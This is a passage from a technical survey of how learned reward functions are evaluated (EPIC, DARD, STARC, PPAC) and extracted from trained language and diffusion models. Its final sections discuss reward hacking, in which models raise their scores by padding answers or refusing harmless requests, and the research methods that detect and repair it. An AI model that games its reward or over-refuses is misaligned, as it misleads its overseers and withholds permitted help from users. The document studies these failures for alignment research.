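16 K ‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the rewards, and K is large when the coverage distribution rarely includes the transitions that the optimal policies make. Given enough coverage, the bound holds even in untested environments, but it can be very loose. In the two-state example, a distance of 0.48 gives a bound above 400, although no policy that starts in A can lose more than 9. The distance would have to be below 0.01 for the bound to be informative.

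The main experiment used a maze in which the agent must go round a wall to reach a goal. The researchers learned rewards by four methods and measured each one's EPIC distance from the true reward on random behaviour. They then trained new policies on each learned reward, both in the original maze and in a test maze with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC distance | Return, original maze | Return, test maze |
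|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on labelled rewards | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons of trajectories | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, reward depends on state | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, reward depends on state and action | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

*Adversarial IRL* learns a reward and a policy together, each adjusting to the other. The policies it learned alongside its two rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained from scratch on the same rewards failed. The rewards seem to have been reasonable on the paths the first policies took but wrong on those an untrained policy explores. A recovered reward can therefore give sensible scores to a good model's behaviour and still fail when used to train another model to behave the same way.

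Gleave and colleagues also built a reward to defeat their own test. *Mirage* is identical to the true reward except near one rarely visited state, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Policies trained on it failed badly, with a return of −30.4. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.02 when the transitions came from random behaviour and almost exactly 0 when they came from an expert, because neither often visits that state. The distance rose to 0.40 with a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which gets round the wall and then wanders. Gleave and colleagues note that any black-box test, including the rollout test, is informative only about the transitions it visits.

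### DARD: only transitions that could happen

A learned reward function is usually a neural network, and its output for an impossible transition is likely to be arbitrary because nothing like that transition appears in the training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. EPIC includes the scores for such transitions in its averages.

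Their *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance* (DARD) draws the next states from a model of the environment:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ],

where S′ is a state that the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one that it could reach from s′. The last term can still pair two states with no possible step between them, but they are at least close together. DARD then uses the Pearson distance, as EPIC does.

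To test the idea, Wulfe and colleagues wrote a reward that equals a shaped version of the true one on possible transitions and returns random noise on impossible ones. In a task where the agent must avoid bouncing balls, this reward's distance from the true one was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. Policies trained on it did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward.

The difference also affected rewards learned from data. In a robot arm task, policies trained on a regression-based reward had an average return of 82, and those trained on a preference-based reward had 33. On transitions from random behaviour, EPIC rated the preference-based reward as slightly closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.165, against 0.182 for the regression-based one), while DARD correctly rated the regression-based reward as closer (0.050 against 0.064). DARD gave the same order when a learned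 model of the environment replaced the simulator.

DARD assumes that the environment won't change much. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it works poorly when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, such as when a robot moves in tiny steps and its reward is its distance from a goal. The differences that DARD relies on are then so small that noise in the learned reward can swamp them.

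### STARC: distances with bounds on both sides

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that a small EPIC distance doesn't guarantee a small loss, and that a large one doesn't imply a large loss. EPIC's bound depends on the size of the rewards, but what matters is the difference in return between the best and worst policies. Adding 100 to every reward in the two-state example leaves that difference at 9 but makes the bound more than a hundred times larger. More seriously, EPIC could assign a small distance to two rewards that agree on enormous values for impossible transitions but disagree about everything that can happen. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC has no bound relative to the range of returns, and that it sometimes gives a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment.

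They also criticize DARD, which removes potential shaping but not S′-redistribution. In their example, three states follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does, and two reward functions are both zero on every transition that can happen. All policies are therefore equally good under either reward. DARD still gives the two a positive distance because they differ on impossible transitions. It also has no proven regret bound.

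Their alternative, *Standardised Reward Comparison* (STARC), is a family of distances that share three steps:

1. Put each reward in a canonical form that removes both shaping and S′-redistribution.
2. Divide it by its size, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

One option for the first step is to pick any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and compute each state's value V under it. The canonical reward is the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the next states that action a can lead to.

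For any member of the family, Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds. Suppose the recovered reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Then the true return lost by moving from π₁ to π₂ is at most

U × (range of true returns) × distance,

where U is a constant for the environment and the version of STARC. There is also always *some* pair of policies, rated this way by the recovered reward, for which the loss is at least a smaller constant times the same product. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance can have a lower bound in arbitrary environments, because in some of them actions have no effect and regret is always zero. STARC avoids this by referring to one environment at a time.

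In the example with swapped actions, the canonical value under the true reward is 0.82 for the action that leads to B and −0.82 for the other, both before and after the swap. The reward that penalises the label "stay" has the same values before the swap, but afterwards it has −0.08 for the action that leads to B and 0.08 for the other. Dividing by size then makes it the exact opposite of the true reward.

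| Distance of the "stay" penalty from the true reward | Original environment | After the swap | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1 |
| DARD | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| STARC, with Euclidean lengths | 0 | 2 | 2 |

EPIC indicates that the rewards differ in some environment, without identifying which one. DARD and STARC determine whether the rewards differ in a specified environment, so someone who intends to plan in a changed environment should use the new transitions in the calculation.

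Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, 0.86 for STARC with Euclidean lengths, and 0.87 for STARC with sums of absolute values. In larger environments, the distance has to be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be far too high. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was about 0.9, though the exact distance is 0. Skalse and colleagues think this happens because the calculation adds up absolute values, so errors can't cancel. The estimates still put five rewards in the expected order, but using such an estimate in a regret bound would be a mistake.

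### When there is no reference reward

EPIC, DARD and STARC measure a reward's distance from a reference reward, which someone extracting a reward from a real model usually doesn't have. These distances are still useful for testing an extraction method. A researcher can train a model on a known reward, extract a reward from the model, and measure the distance between the two. A small distance supports using the method on similar models, but it doesn't show that the reward extracted from a different model is accurate, because that model's training may have stopped earlier or gone wrong in some other way.

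*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a test that needs neither a reference reward nor reinforcement learning on the candidate. The test starts from pairs of trajectories that share a starting state, one preferred and one rejected, and assumes that the preferred ones come from an expert who is optimal for the unknown true reward.

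The method imitates the rejected trajectories to get a poor policy. From the preferred ones, it estimates Q(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in state s and following the expert afterwards. It then improves the poor policy step by step, making each action more likely if its Q-value is above the policy's average in that state:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp( (Q(s, a) − average Q) / α ).

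The constant α controls the size of each step. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the Q-values are exact, every step raises the policy's value under the true reward until it matches the expert. This produces a series of policies in a known order of quality. The method then ranks the policies by their return under the candidate reward and compares this ranking with the known order. The average rank correlation is the *Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient* (PPAC), which runs from −1 to 1.

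Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to improve on an earlier measure called TAC, which checks only whether a candidate agrees with pairwise preferences. They tested both on a grid task where the agent fetches a key, opens a door and reaches a goal:

| Candidate reward | TAC | PPAC |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| True reward with potential shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.64 |
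| Large bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Constant reward | −1.00 | −0.94 |

TAC could not distinguish a good reward from one with a large distraction built in. The results for a simulated running robot were similar. Wang and colleagues also report that STARC did not show the shaped reward to be equivalent to the true one, giving a distance of 1.32 in the grid task. The exact distance is 0, so the discrepancy is probably the sampling error that Skalse and colleagues had already described.

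The constant reward may not score near 0, even though it seems to carry no information, because episodes can differ in length. Better policies reach the goal sooner, so they collect less of a positive constant. A constant of −1 per step would presumably have scored well, and deservedly, because it favours reaching the goal quickly. Adding a constant to a reward can therefore change its PPAC, contrary to what Wang and colleagues claim, unless all episodes have the same length.

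In reward extraction, the trained model would serve as the expert, so PPAC would assume that the model is optimal. Many extraction methods make the same assumption, so a high score would partly reflect the assumption that produced the reward. If the model picks up useless keys because it is easily distracted, PPAC will give higher scores to reward functions that assign value to keys. Wang and colleagues also say that a high score certifies a reward only in the situations the trajectories cover, and that the guarantee weakens when there is too little data to estimate Q well.

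As another substitute for a reference, Gleave and colleagues suggest extracting rewards with several methods or from several datasets, measuring the distances between the rewards, and looking for clusters. They expect rewards in larger clusters to be more likely to be correct, because several methods produced similar rewards.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods are more independent. If ten methods all treat Alice as perfectly rational, they may well all infer that she doesn't care about her paper. Similarly, all methods that assume a rational tea drinker will give the same answer about tea, which is no reason to reject the anti-rational planner. Agreement between methods with different behavioural models, or between rewards learned from preferences and from demonstrations, is better evidence because the same mistake is less likely to affect both. Disagreement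 is more reliable evidence than agreement, because if two recovered rewards are far apart under STARC in the environment of interest, they can't both be close to the target there.

### Predicting what the system will do

Existing tests mostly measure whether a reward would be good to optimise or good for ranking things. The usual experiments train a new policy on the recovered reward and score it under a true reward, which shows whether the recovered reward is good for learning the task. Adam Shimi, an AI alignment researcher, looked for a test of whether a reward inferred for a particular system predicts what that system does, and could find no established one. *Agents and Devices* compares a goal-based explanation with a rule-based one, which he thought was a step in the right direction but was meant for a different question.

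He tentatively proposed using the reward to train policies from many initial conditions, then mixing them. The mixture gives a probability for each action in each state, which one can compare with the system's choices. Mixing makes sense because a reward may have many good policies, and different training runs find different ones.

The proposal has two weaknesses. First, the mixture may predict badly because training failed, which is the same confound the rollout test has. Second, if the comparison uses the same kind of situation as the extraction did, a good match is almost no evidence for the recovered reward, since almost any policy has some reward that fits it.

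A sound test would hold out whole kinds of situation in which rival rewards predict different actions, not just a random tenth of the prompts. In CoinRun, more levels with the coin at the end would have fit every candidate reward, while one wall that the agent could walk through separated two of them. The tester should also fix the behavioural model and its noise level before looking at the held-out behaviour, because a noise level chosen afterwards can make a bad reward appear to fit. The reward should also predict better than a method that uses no reward, such as a simple rule or an imitator that learned from the same data and extends its habits to the new situations. If the imitator predicts just as well, the test gives no reason to think the reward captures more than habits.

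The two-state agent that chooses "go" 61% of the time shows why the choice of situation matters. In the original environment, a reward for being in B and a preference for the action "go" predict the same choices. After the swap, an agent that adapts to pursue B would choose "stay" 61% of the time, while one that likes "go" would still choose "go" 61% of the time. About 45 observed choices would then be enough, on average, to favour the right description by 100 to 1.

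If training left the agent with a fixed habit of choosing "go", the prediction test selects a reward for choosing "go", even though the training reward was for being in B. This result is correct because the test identifies a behavioural reward for the situations it covers. In CoinRun, a reward for touching coins would fail the test, although it was both the training reward and the intended one. "Bob values smoking" would pass, but a helpful assistant should perhaps not act on it.

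The table matches the main uses of a recovered reward to these tests.

| What the reward is for | Suitable test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training a policy in a known environment | Rollout test there, comparing the new policy's return under the recovered reward with the original model's | Behaviour in other environments |
| Planning in a specified new environment | STARC, or DARD for learned rewards, with the new transitions and a reference reward | Transitions that the samples missed |
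| Planning in environments nobody can specify yet | EPIC with broad coverage and a reference reward | How large the loss could be, unless the distance is tiny |
| Ranking or filtering responses | Accuracy on held-out preferences about similar responses | What happens under heavy optimisation |
| Comparing policies | STARC with a reference reward; PPAC with only preferred and rejected trajectories | For PPAC, whether the expert was optimal |
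| Showing that an extraction method works | Recovery of a known reward, measured with STARC | Whether it works on models trained differently |
| Predicting a particular system | Held-out situations where rival rewards disagree, with an imitator as the baseline | The training reward and the intended reward |

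## Extracting a reward from a trained model

Anyone who can read the probabilities that an aligned language model and its base model give to each response can directly calculate a reward that perfectly explains the aligned model's responses. Researchers who train a separate network to recover a reward therefore have to show that the network is useful in a way this calculation is not.

### The log-ratio reward

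RLHF maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) and π(y) be the probabilities that the base model and the aligned model give to response y, and let r(y) be its score. The objective is the sum over all responses of

π(y) × [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ].

To find the best π, define another distribution q. Multiply each base probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by whatever number Z makes the results add up to 1:

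q(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z.

Solving this for r(y) and putting the answer into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ q).

The first term doesn't depend on the aligned model. The second is largest when π and q are the same. Training that reaches the optimum therefore produces exactly q, and the score behind it is

r(y) = β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + β log Z.

Z varies between prompts but not between responses to the same prompt. The last term is therefore a constant for each prompt and has no effect on what the model does. Dropping it leaves the *log-ratio reward*. Here it is for a prompt with three possible responses and β = 1:

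| Response | Base probability | Aligned probability | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.92 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.92 |

Multiplying each base probability by the exponential of its reward gives back the aligned probabilities. With β = 0.1, the same two models would give rewards of −0.09, 0 and 0.09.

The reward measures how much training changed a response's probability. B gets zero because training did not change its probability, even though the aligned model gives B more often than A. A model that maximised this reward without a penalty would always give C, whereas the aligned model gives C half the time. Training on this reward recovers the aligned model only if it starts from the same base model and uses the same β.

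A model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for the successive word fragments. The log-ratio is therefore a sum over fragments, so we can see where in a response the two models differ most.

### Any two models have one

The calculation requires only that both models give some probability to the same responses, so it returns a reward even if the aligned model was never trained on one. This is the language-model version of Cao and colleagues' result that, for any policy that gives each action a nonzero probability, some reward fits it. If the developers had just trained the base model to imitate legal letters, the formula would return a reward for sounding like a lawyer. The formula also works with the two models swapped, in which case the base model in the table is the optimum for rewards of 0.92, 0 and −0.92.

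The recovered reward also depends on which model serves as the base. If the base probabilities had been 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the same aligned model would have rewards of 0.69, 0 and −0.18, and C would look like something the model avoids. This choice comes up in practice because developers usually train a model in several stages. Comparing the finished model with the earliest version mixes the effects of imitating examples and reward training. To isolate the effects of reward training, the base must be the version from just before that training began.

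A log-ratio reward is a table with one entry for each pair of prompt and response. It restates the difference between two models without explaining it, so finding such a reward is not evidence that a model pursues it.

### What a separate network can add

A reward network can't contain more information about the two models than the log-ratio does, because the log-ratio and the base model together determine the aligned model exactly. The network can still be more convenient or easier to understand.

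Training a network to estimate the log-ratio from samples is useful when someone can sample a model's text but can't see its probabilities, and so can't calculate the ratio directly. A small network also takes less compute to run than two large language models. When both models assign an unusual response extremely low probability, the log-ratio is the difference between two large negative numbers and may be mostly noise. A network that learns a smoother function might give a more sensible score, though it might also be wrong in a way that nobody notices. Finally, researchers can design a network so that its score is a sum of separate parts and then examine the parts.

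Compressing the log-ratio into a simple function can provide some of the evidence that the log-ratio alone lacks. If the function predicts the log-ratio on kinds of prompt it wasn't fitted to, training must have changed the model in a consistent way. This doesn't show that the model pursues the reward, because training a model to imitate legal letters would also change it consistently.

### Estimating the log-ratio from samples

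*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) and *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) present two of the main methods for extracting a reward from a language model. Both methods sample responses to the same prompt from the aligned model and the base model, then fit a reward that scores the aligned model's response higher.

Take one response from each model and shuffle them. The probability that y₁ is the one from the aligned model is

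π(y₁)π₀(y₂) / [ π(y₁)π₀(y₂) + π(y₂)π₀(y₁) ].

Dividing top and bottom by π₀(y₁)π₀(y₂) leaves only the ratios π/π₀. A network that scores responses and converts the difference in scores into a probability with the logistic function is therefore as accurate as possible when its scores equal the log-ratios, up to a constant for each prompt. Z cancels out, and we don't need to know the probability of any response. For example, if the two responses are C and A, the probability that C came from the aligned model is 86%, which is also the probability given by scores of 0.92 for C and −0.92 for A.

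So a network that seems to be learning the aligned model's preferences is also learning to recognise its text. In the three-response example, even a perfect network would pick out the aligned model's response only about 70% of the time (counting identical responses as a coin toss), because both models can give any of the three. The same accuracy would be poor for a pair of models that differ more. Researchers who have both models' probabilities can calculate the highest possible accuracy from the log-ratio.

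### When labels replace the model's own text

The argument above assumes that the two models actually produced the pairs of responses. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) described pairs of this kind in an earlier paper, *Insights from the Inverse*, but their best results did not come from such pairs. They used RLHF to train two Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the known reward. Then they tried to recover that reward with maximum-margin IRL. They kept the base network fixed and trained one linear layer on top, using a loss that penalised scoring a toxic text above a non-toxic one more heavily than it rewarded the correct order.

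Joselowitz and colleagues describe a method that takes non-toxic text from the RLHF model and toxic text from the base model, but their main experiment used text from Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity. Each round of training drew 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences from a pool of 1,500, an approach they describe as learning from "perfect demonstrations". The recovered rewards classified held-out comments with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. Because the training signal came from the labels, the procedure would have recovered the same preference for non-toxic comments even if RLHF had taught the models something unrelated to toxicity.

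A smaller demonstration came closer to real extraction. The model completed sentences of the form "The [someone] is [adjective]". Before RLHF, 151 of its 500 adjectives were on a list of toxic words and 217 were on a list of non-toxic ones. Afterwards, 499 were non-toxic. Joselowitz and colleagues then compared the RLHF model's non-toxic outputs with only the toxic outputs from the base model. Leaving out the base model's 217 non-toxic outputs built the difference the method was supposed to find into the data. With a fair sample from the base model, the method would have had to identify that difference without this help.

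They also ran the extraction on text from a poorly conducted RLHF run, which had hardly changed how toxic the text was. The reward recovered for the smaller model was 50% accurate, no better than guessing. They present this as a way of diagnosing bad RLHF, and it is the right result when training has barely changed the model's behaviour. This leaves the main experiment without a case in which a well-trained model's own text led to an accurate reward.

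The accuracy figures also obscure how often the recovered reward misses toxic comments. In the researchers' error analysis, the reward for the smaller model recognised 99.2% of the non-toxic comments but only 50% of the toxic ones. That gives an accuracy of about 75% on a balanced test set, so the figure of 84% presumably comes from a different threshold or a different point in training. Toxic comments scored 1.07 on average, just above zero, so a threshold at zero classifies many of them as non-toxic. When the researchers removed an insult from a complaint to a Wikipedia editor, the true reward rose from 1.28 to 4.13, but the recovered reward rose only from 1.37 to 1.39.

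Finally, they retrained the models on the recovered rewards and measured the probability of toxic continuations to a standard set of prompts:

| Model | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| RLHF with the known reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| RLHF with the recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| RLHF with the reward from the poor run | 16.5% | 23.6% |

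For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked as well as the known one. The comparison is not very informative for the larger model, because even the known reward reduced toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points. Both results mainly show that a classifier trained on toxicity labels can make a model less toxic.

Sixty rounds of training produced sixty slightly different rewards, and eight of them classified comments about equally well. Some gave toxic comments large penalties, while others gave non-toxic comments large bonuses. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because it might reflect the variety of human preferences. I find this unconvincing, because all sixty came from one optimisation run on one set of labels. Some of the differences may also be only shifts or changes of scale.

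### A distribution over rewards

Bou and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Pythia experiments, used text from the models themselves. They trained models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters against a toxicity classifier. In most cases, this cut the share of toxic continuations from 12–26% to 2% or less. For each prompt, they generated one continuation of about 20 word fragments from the model before training and one from the model after. The recovered reward is a weighted sum of fixed features taken from the language model's internal activations for the continuation. It doesn't depend on the prompt, so it couldn't represent a preference for answers that fit the question.

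Like Bayesian IRL, the method returns a probability distribution over the weights rather than a single set of them. It starts from a normal distribution centred on zero for every weight and updates it on the pairs. Calculating the updated distribution exactly is intractable, so Bou and colleagues approximate it with an independent normal distribution for each weight.

The average reward from this distribution picked out the trained model's continuation in 75% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B. In a second experiment, with a reward for helpfulness, it did so in 72.5% and 72.9%. Bou and colleagues don't give the ceiling on accuracy that the log-ratio would set, so it is hard to tell whether the reward missed something or the remaining pairs were indistinguishable. They also describe the probabilities as well calibrated, with a mean squared error of 0.053 for the smaller Llama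 model. At an accuracy of 75%, the error can't be below 0.062, because each wrong answer has a squared error of at least 0.25. The accuracy and the error must therefore come from different probabilities, perhaps because the researchers rescaled them before measuring calibration.

**Contraction.** They divided the pairs into five rounds and used the distribution from each round as the starting point for the next. The distribution narrowed every time. The log determinant of its covariance matrix, their measure of width, fell from −196 after one round to −897 after five, while pairwise accuracy hardly changed (76.0% and 75.2%). They interpret the narrowing as a dramatic reduction in the reward's ambiguity.

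The drop of 701 is less dramatic than it looks because the measure adds up a contribution from every weight. Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 features per activation, and if the reward uses all of them, the typical weight's standard deviation shrank by only about 16%. In an exact Bayesian calculation, dividing the same data into rounds makes no difference, so the narrowing must come either from the additional data in later rounds or from the approximation. As data accumulate, the distribution would narrow around some set of weights even if no weighted sum of these features described what training had changed.

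**Shortcuts.** Bou and colleagues tested whether the reward relies on irrelevant cues by inserting meaningless keywords into prompts. The distribution became less certain about the resulting text. Given one marked and one unmarked output, the uncertainty was higher for the marked one 86–88% of the time. The average reward separated them 63–71% of the time, and an ordinary toxicity classifier was close to chance. Uncertainty also had a 0.989 correlation with the distance between a text's features and those of the training texts.

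That correlation largely follows from the method's assumptions. When a reward is a weighted sum with independent uncertain weights, the variance of a text's reward is

σ₁²φ₁² + σ₂²φ₂² + … ,

where φᵢ is the text's value on feature i and σᵢ is the standard deviation of that feature's weight. Bou and colleagues had standardised the features, so typical text is near zero on all of them. If the σᵢ are broadly similar, the variance is just a measure of how far the text is from typical. The check is a useful detector of unusual text, but it would miss a shortcut that was common in the training pairs. If every response from the trained model had contained a certain keyword, the reward would have favoured the keyword with great confidence.

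The most informative check was to retrain the base model using the average reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from the second to fifth rounds, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as it had under the known reward. If the single-round reward with 76% accuracy caused the broken text, as Bou and colleagues' discussion suggests, then its pairwise accuracy did not reveal the problem. They report retraining only for toxicity, so the helpfulness reward passed much easier tests.

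### Recovering a known reward

Beigi and colleagues tested the extraction method on a harder task. They started from Llama-2-7B, trained it separately on five existing reward models for general helpfulness and safety, and tried to recover each reward model from samples alone. For each prompt, their network receives one response from the aligned model and four from the base model, and learns to identify which one came from the aligned model. The cancellation argument works the same way with five candidates as with two, and they prove that the recovered reward is unique up to a constant for each prompt. Since the training objective leaves out β, the network estimates the original reward divided by β.

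In their introduction they report a correlation of at least 0.89 with the known reward for every reward model. They also say that when they retrained the base model on the recovered reward, its win rate against the original aligned model was within 2% of 50%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Their detailed results are a little weaker:

| Known reward model | Rank correlation | Pearson correlation | Win rate after retraining |
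|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 0.91 | 49.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 48.9% |
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 0.89 | 48.5% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 0.88 | 47.8% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 0.86 | 45.8% |

Only one reward model reached a rank correlation of 0.89, and two of the win rates were more than 2 points below 50%. These are still good results for a method that uses only text. The recovered rewards agreed with the known ones on 84–88% of pairs, and about 90% of the responses in the top tenth under one reward were also in the top tenth under the other.

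Under the known reward, the base model averaged 2.15 and the aligned model 4.55. Retraining on the recovered reward reached 4.41, or 94% of the gain. Of the simpler methods, fine-tuning the base model to imitate the aligned model's responses reached only 3.78, but direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, reached 4.52. Beigi and colleagues built their method to obtain a reward they could analyse, and given DPO's higher score, they don't claim it is the best way to copy a model.

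The retrained model also gave noticeably different responses from the aligned model, despite earning nearly the same reward. Its KL divergence from the aligned model was 0.024, which Beigi and colleagues describe as low. But the untouched base model's divergence was only 0.046, so retraining had removed about half of the difference.

The experiments offer some evidence of compression. Increasing the reward network from 24 million to 98 million parameters raised the rank correlation from 0.78 to 0.89, and doubling the size from there made no difference. A passage on other language models suggests that the network may also use features from a much larger model, which would mean less compression. Increasing the number of pairs from 5,000 to 50,000 raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89, after which it levelled off. Beigi and colleagues had both models, so they could have calculated the log-ratio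 and its correlation with the known reward. They don't report that correlation, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining error comes from the network and how much from training that stopped short of the optimum.

The language models in these extraction experiments have at most 8 billion parameters, and each was trained on a single reward that the researchers chose. A commercial model may have been trained in several rounds with different rewards. The log-ratio would then combine those rewards, and there would be no single known function to check the result against.

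### Why a correlation of 0.89 is not an EPIC distance

These figures are correlations between raw scores, so they don't imply a near-zero EPIC distance, even though EPIC also uses a correlation. When an episode is a single response, EPIC's first step amounts to subtracting from each score the average score of responses to the same prompt. Without that step, a correlation can overstate or understate how closely the rewards agree.

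Suppose there are two prompts with two responses each:

| Response | True reward | Recovered reward | True, minus prompt average | Recovered, minus prompt average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, first response | 10 | 9 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Easy prompt, second response | 9 | 10 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hard prompt, first response | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Hard prompt, second response | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

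The raw rewards have a correlation of 0.98 because both are high for the easy prompt and low for the hard one. But the recovered reward ranks the wrong response higher every time. Subtracting the averages gives a correlation of −1 and an EPIC distance of 1, the largest possible.

The raw correlation can also be low when two reward functions lead to identical behaviour. If the true rewards are 1 and 0 for both prompts, and the recovered rewards are 11 and 10 for one prompt and 1 and 0 for the other, the correlation is only 0.10. This error seems more likely than the opposite one for Beigi and colleagues' method, because its training gives the network no information about the constant added to each prompt's rewards. They don't say whether they calculated the correlations within prompts or across them. Their pairwise accuracy and retraining results make a complete reversal like the one in the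 table very unlikely.

Even a correlation between properly centred rewards would need converting to an EPIC distance. EPIC's formula turns a Pearson correlation of 0.89 into a distance of 0.23. That would be hard to interpret, because it lies between the distances of the rewards that trained good policies in Gleave and colleagues' maze and the distances of those that failed. The formula doesn't use the rank correlation.

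### Finding flaws in the reward and repairing them

Beigi and colleagues wanted to find *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward without improving its responses. They studied a model that learned to write at unnecessary length, another that learned to refuse harmless requests, and an artificial setting in which a second reward model represented true quality.

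To take the recovered reward apart, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites another network's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The last step of the reward network is a weighted sum, so the score becomes a sum as well:

reward ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + constant,

where fᵢ is how strongly feature i is active and ωᵢ is its fixed weight. If a feature for repeating the question has a weight of 0.5 and an activity of 2, it adds 1 to the score.

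The next step requires responses known to be hacked, and Beigi and colleagues say about 100 to 500 are enough. For each feature, they compare its average contribution on these responses with its usual contribution, and flag it if the average is positive and more than two standard deviations above normal. A feature for general helpfulness may add a lot to the score of a hacked response, but the method doesn't flag it because it adds a lot to other responses too.

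For the long-winded model, this flagged 22 features. GPT-4o summarised the text that activated each one most strongly, and the features fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. For the overcautious model, it flagged 19 features related to refusals, hedging and mentions of safety. Beigi and colleagues say the method found these patterns without being told what to look for. That is true of the individual features, but the researchers had already chosen examples of excessive length and excessive caution, and the text they gave GPT-4o came from those examples.

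The total contribution of the flagged features then serves as a detector. A standard way to score a detector is the probability that it ranks a random hacked response above a random normal one (0.5 is chance):

| Case | Flagged features | Raw reward score | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial setting | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Excessive length | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Excessive caution | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

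Beigi and colleagues also claim a precision above 90%, meaning that more than nine in ten flagged cases are real hacking. The table can't support that claim, because precision depends on the detector's threshold and on how common hacking is, and they don't report precision at any threshold.

They tried four repairs. The simplest trains the model further on the recovered reward without the flagged features. The second subtracts the flagged part as a penalty, and the third limits how much the flagged part may contribute. The fourth avoids reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the model on selected responses. It samples 16 responses to each prompt and keeps the one that scores best with the penalty included, unless the flagged features still contribute too much.

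| Method | True quality score | Refusals of harmless requests | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 3.52 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| InfoRM, the best rival method | 3.95 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Remove flagged features | 4.21 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Penalise flagged features | 4.38 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Limit flagged features | 4.35 | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Fine-tune on selected responses | 4.12 | 11.5% | 90.2% |

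All four repairs did better than the other methods, and the model still refused harmful requests. This is the strongest practical result for an extracted reward in any of these experiments. But most of the other methods, such as a stronger KL penalty, don't use examples of hacked responses. A fairer comparison would be to train an ordinary classifier on the same few hundred examples and penalise whatever it flags. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from recovering a reward and how much from having the examples. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that needing examples limits the method when nobody has anticipated the kind of hacking.

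### Diffusion models and rewards written as code

The log-ratio idea also applies to systems that don't produce text. A *diffusion model* generates an image, or a planned path for a robot, by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Its output at each step approximates the gradient of the log-probability, which shows what small changes would make the result more probable. Subtracting one diffusion model's output from another's therefore gives the gradient of their log-ratio, even though neither model outputs a probability.

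Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023), in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, trained a network so that its gradient matches this difference. They call the result a *relative reward* because it is defined by a pair of models. They prove that, for perfect models, it exists and is unique up to a constant. With real, imperfect diffusion models, the difference between outputs may not be the gradient of any function, so the method looks for the function whose gradient comes closest. A large remaining mismatch could be a sign that the reward describes the two models badly. The log-ratio of two language models can't provide this check, because it always fits the two models exactly.

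Nuti and colleagues compared a model of aimless exploration in a maze with a model of paths to a goal, and the recovered reward was highest at the goal. In simulated walking and running tasks, steering a weak model with the recovered reward substantially improved its performance. They also compared the image generator Stable Diffusion with a version designed to be safer. The recovered reward gave lower scores to violent and hateful images, although it was learned without labels marking which images were harmful. They call it a "reward-like" function because the safer version need not have been trained to maximise a reward.

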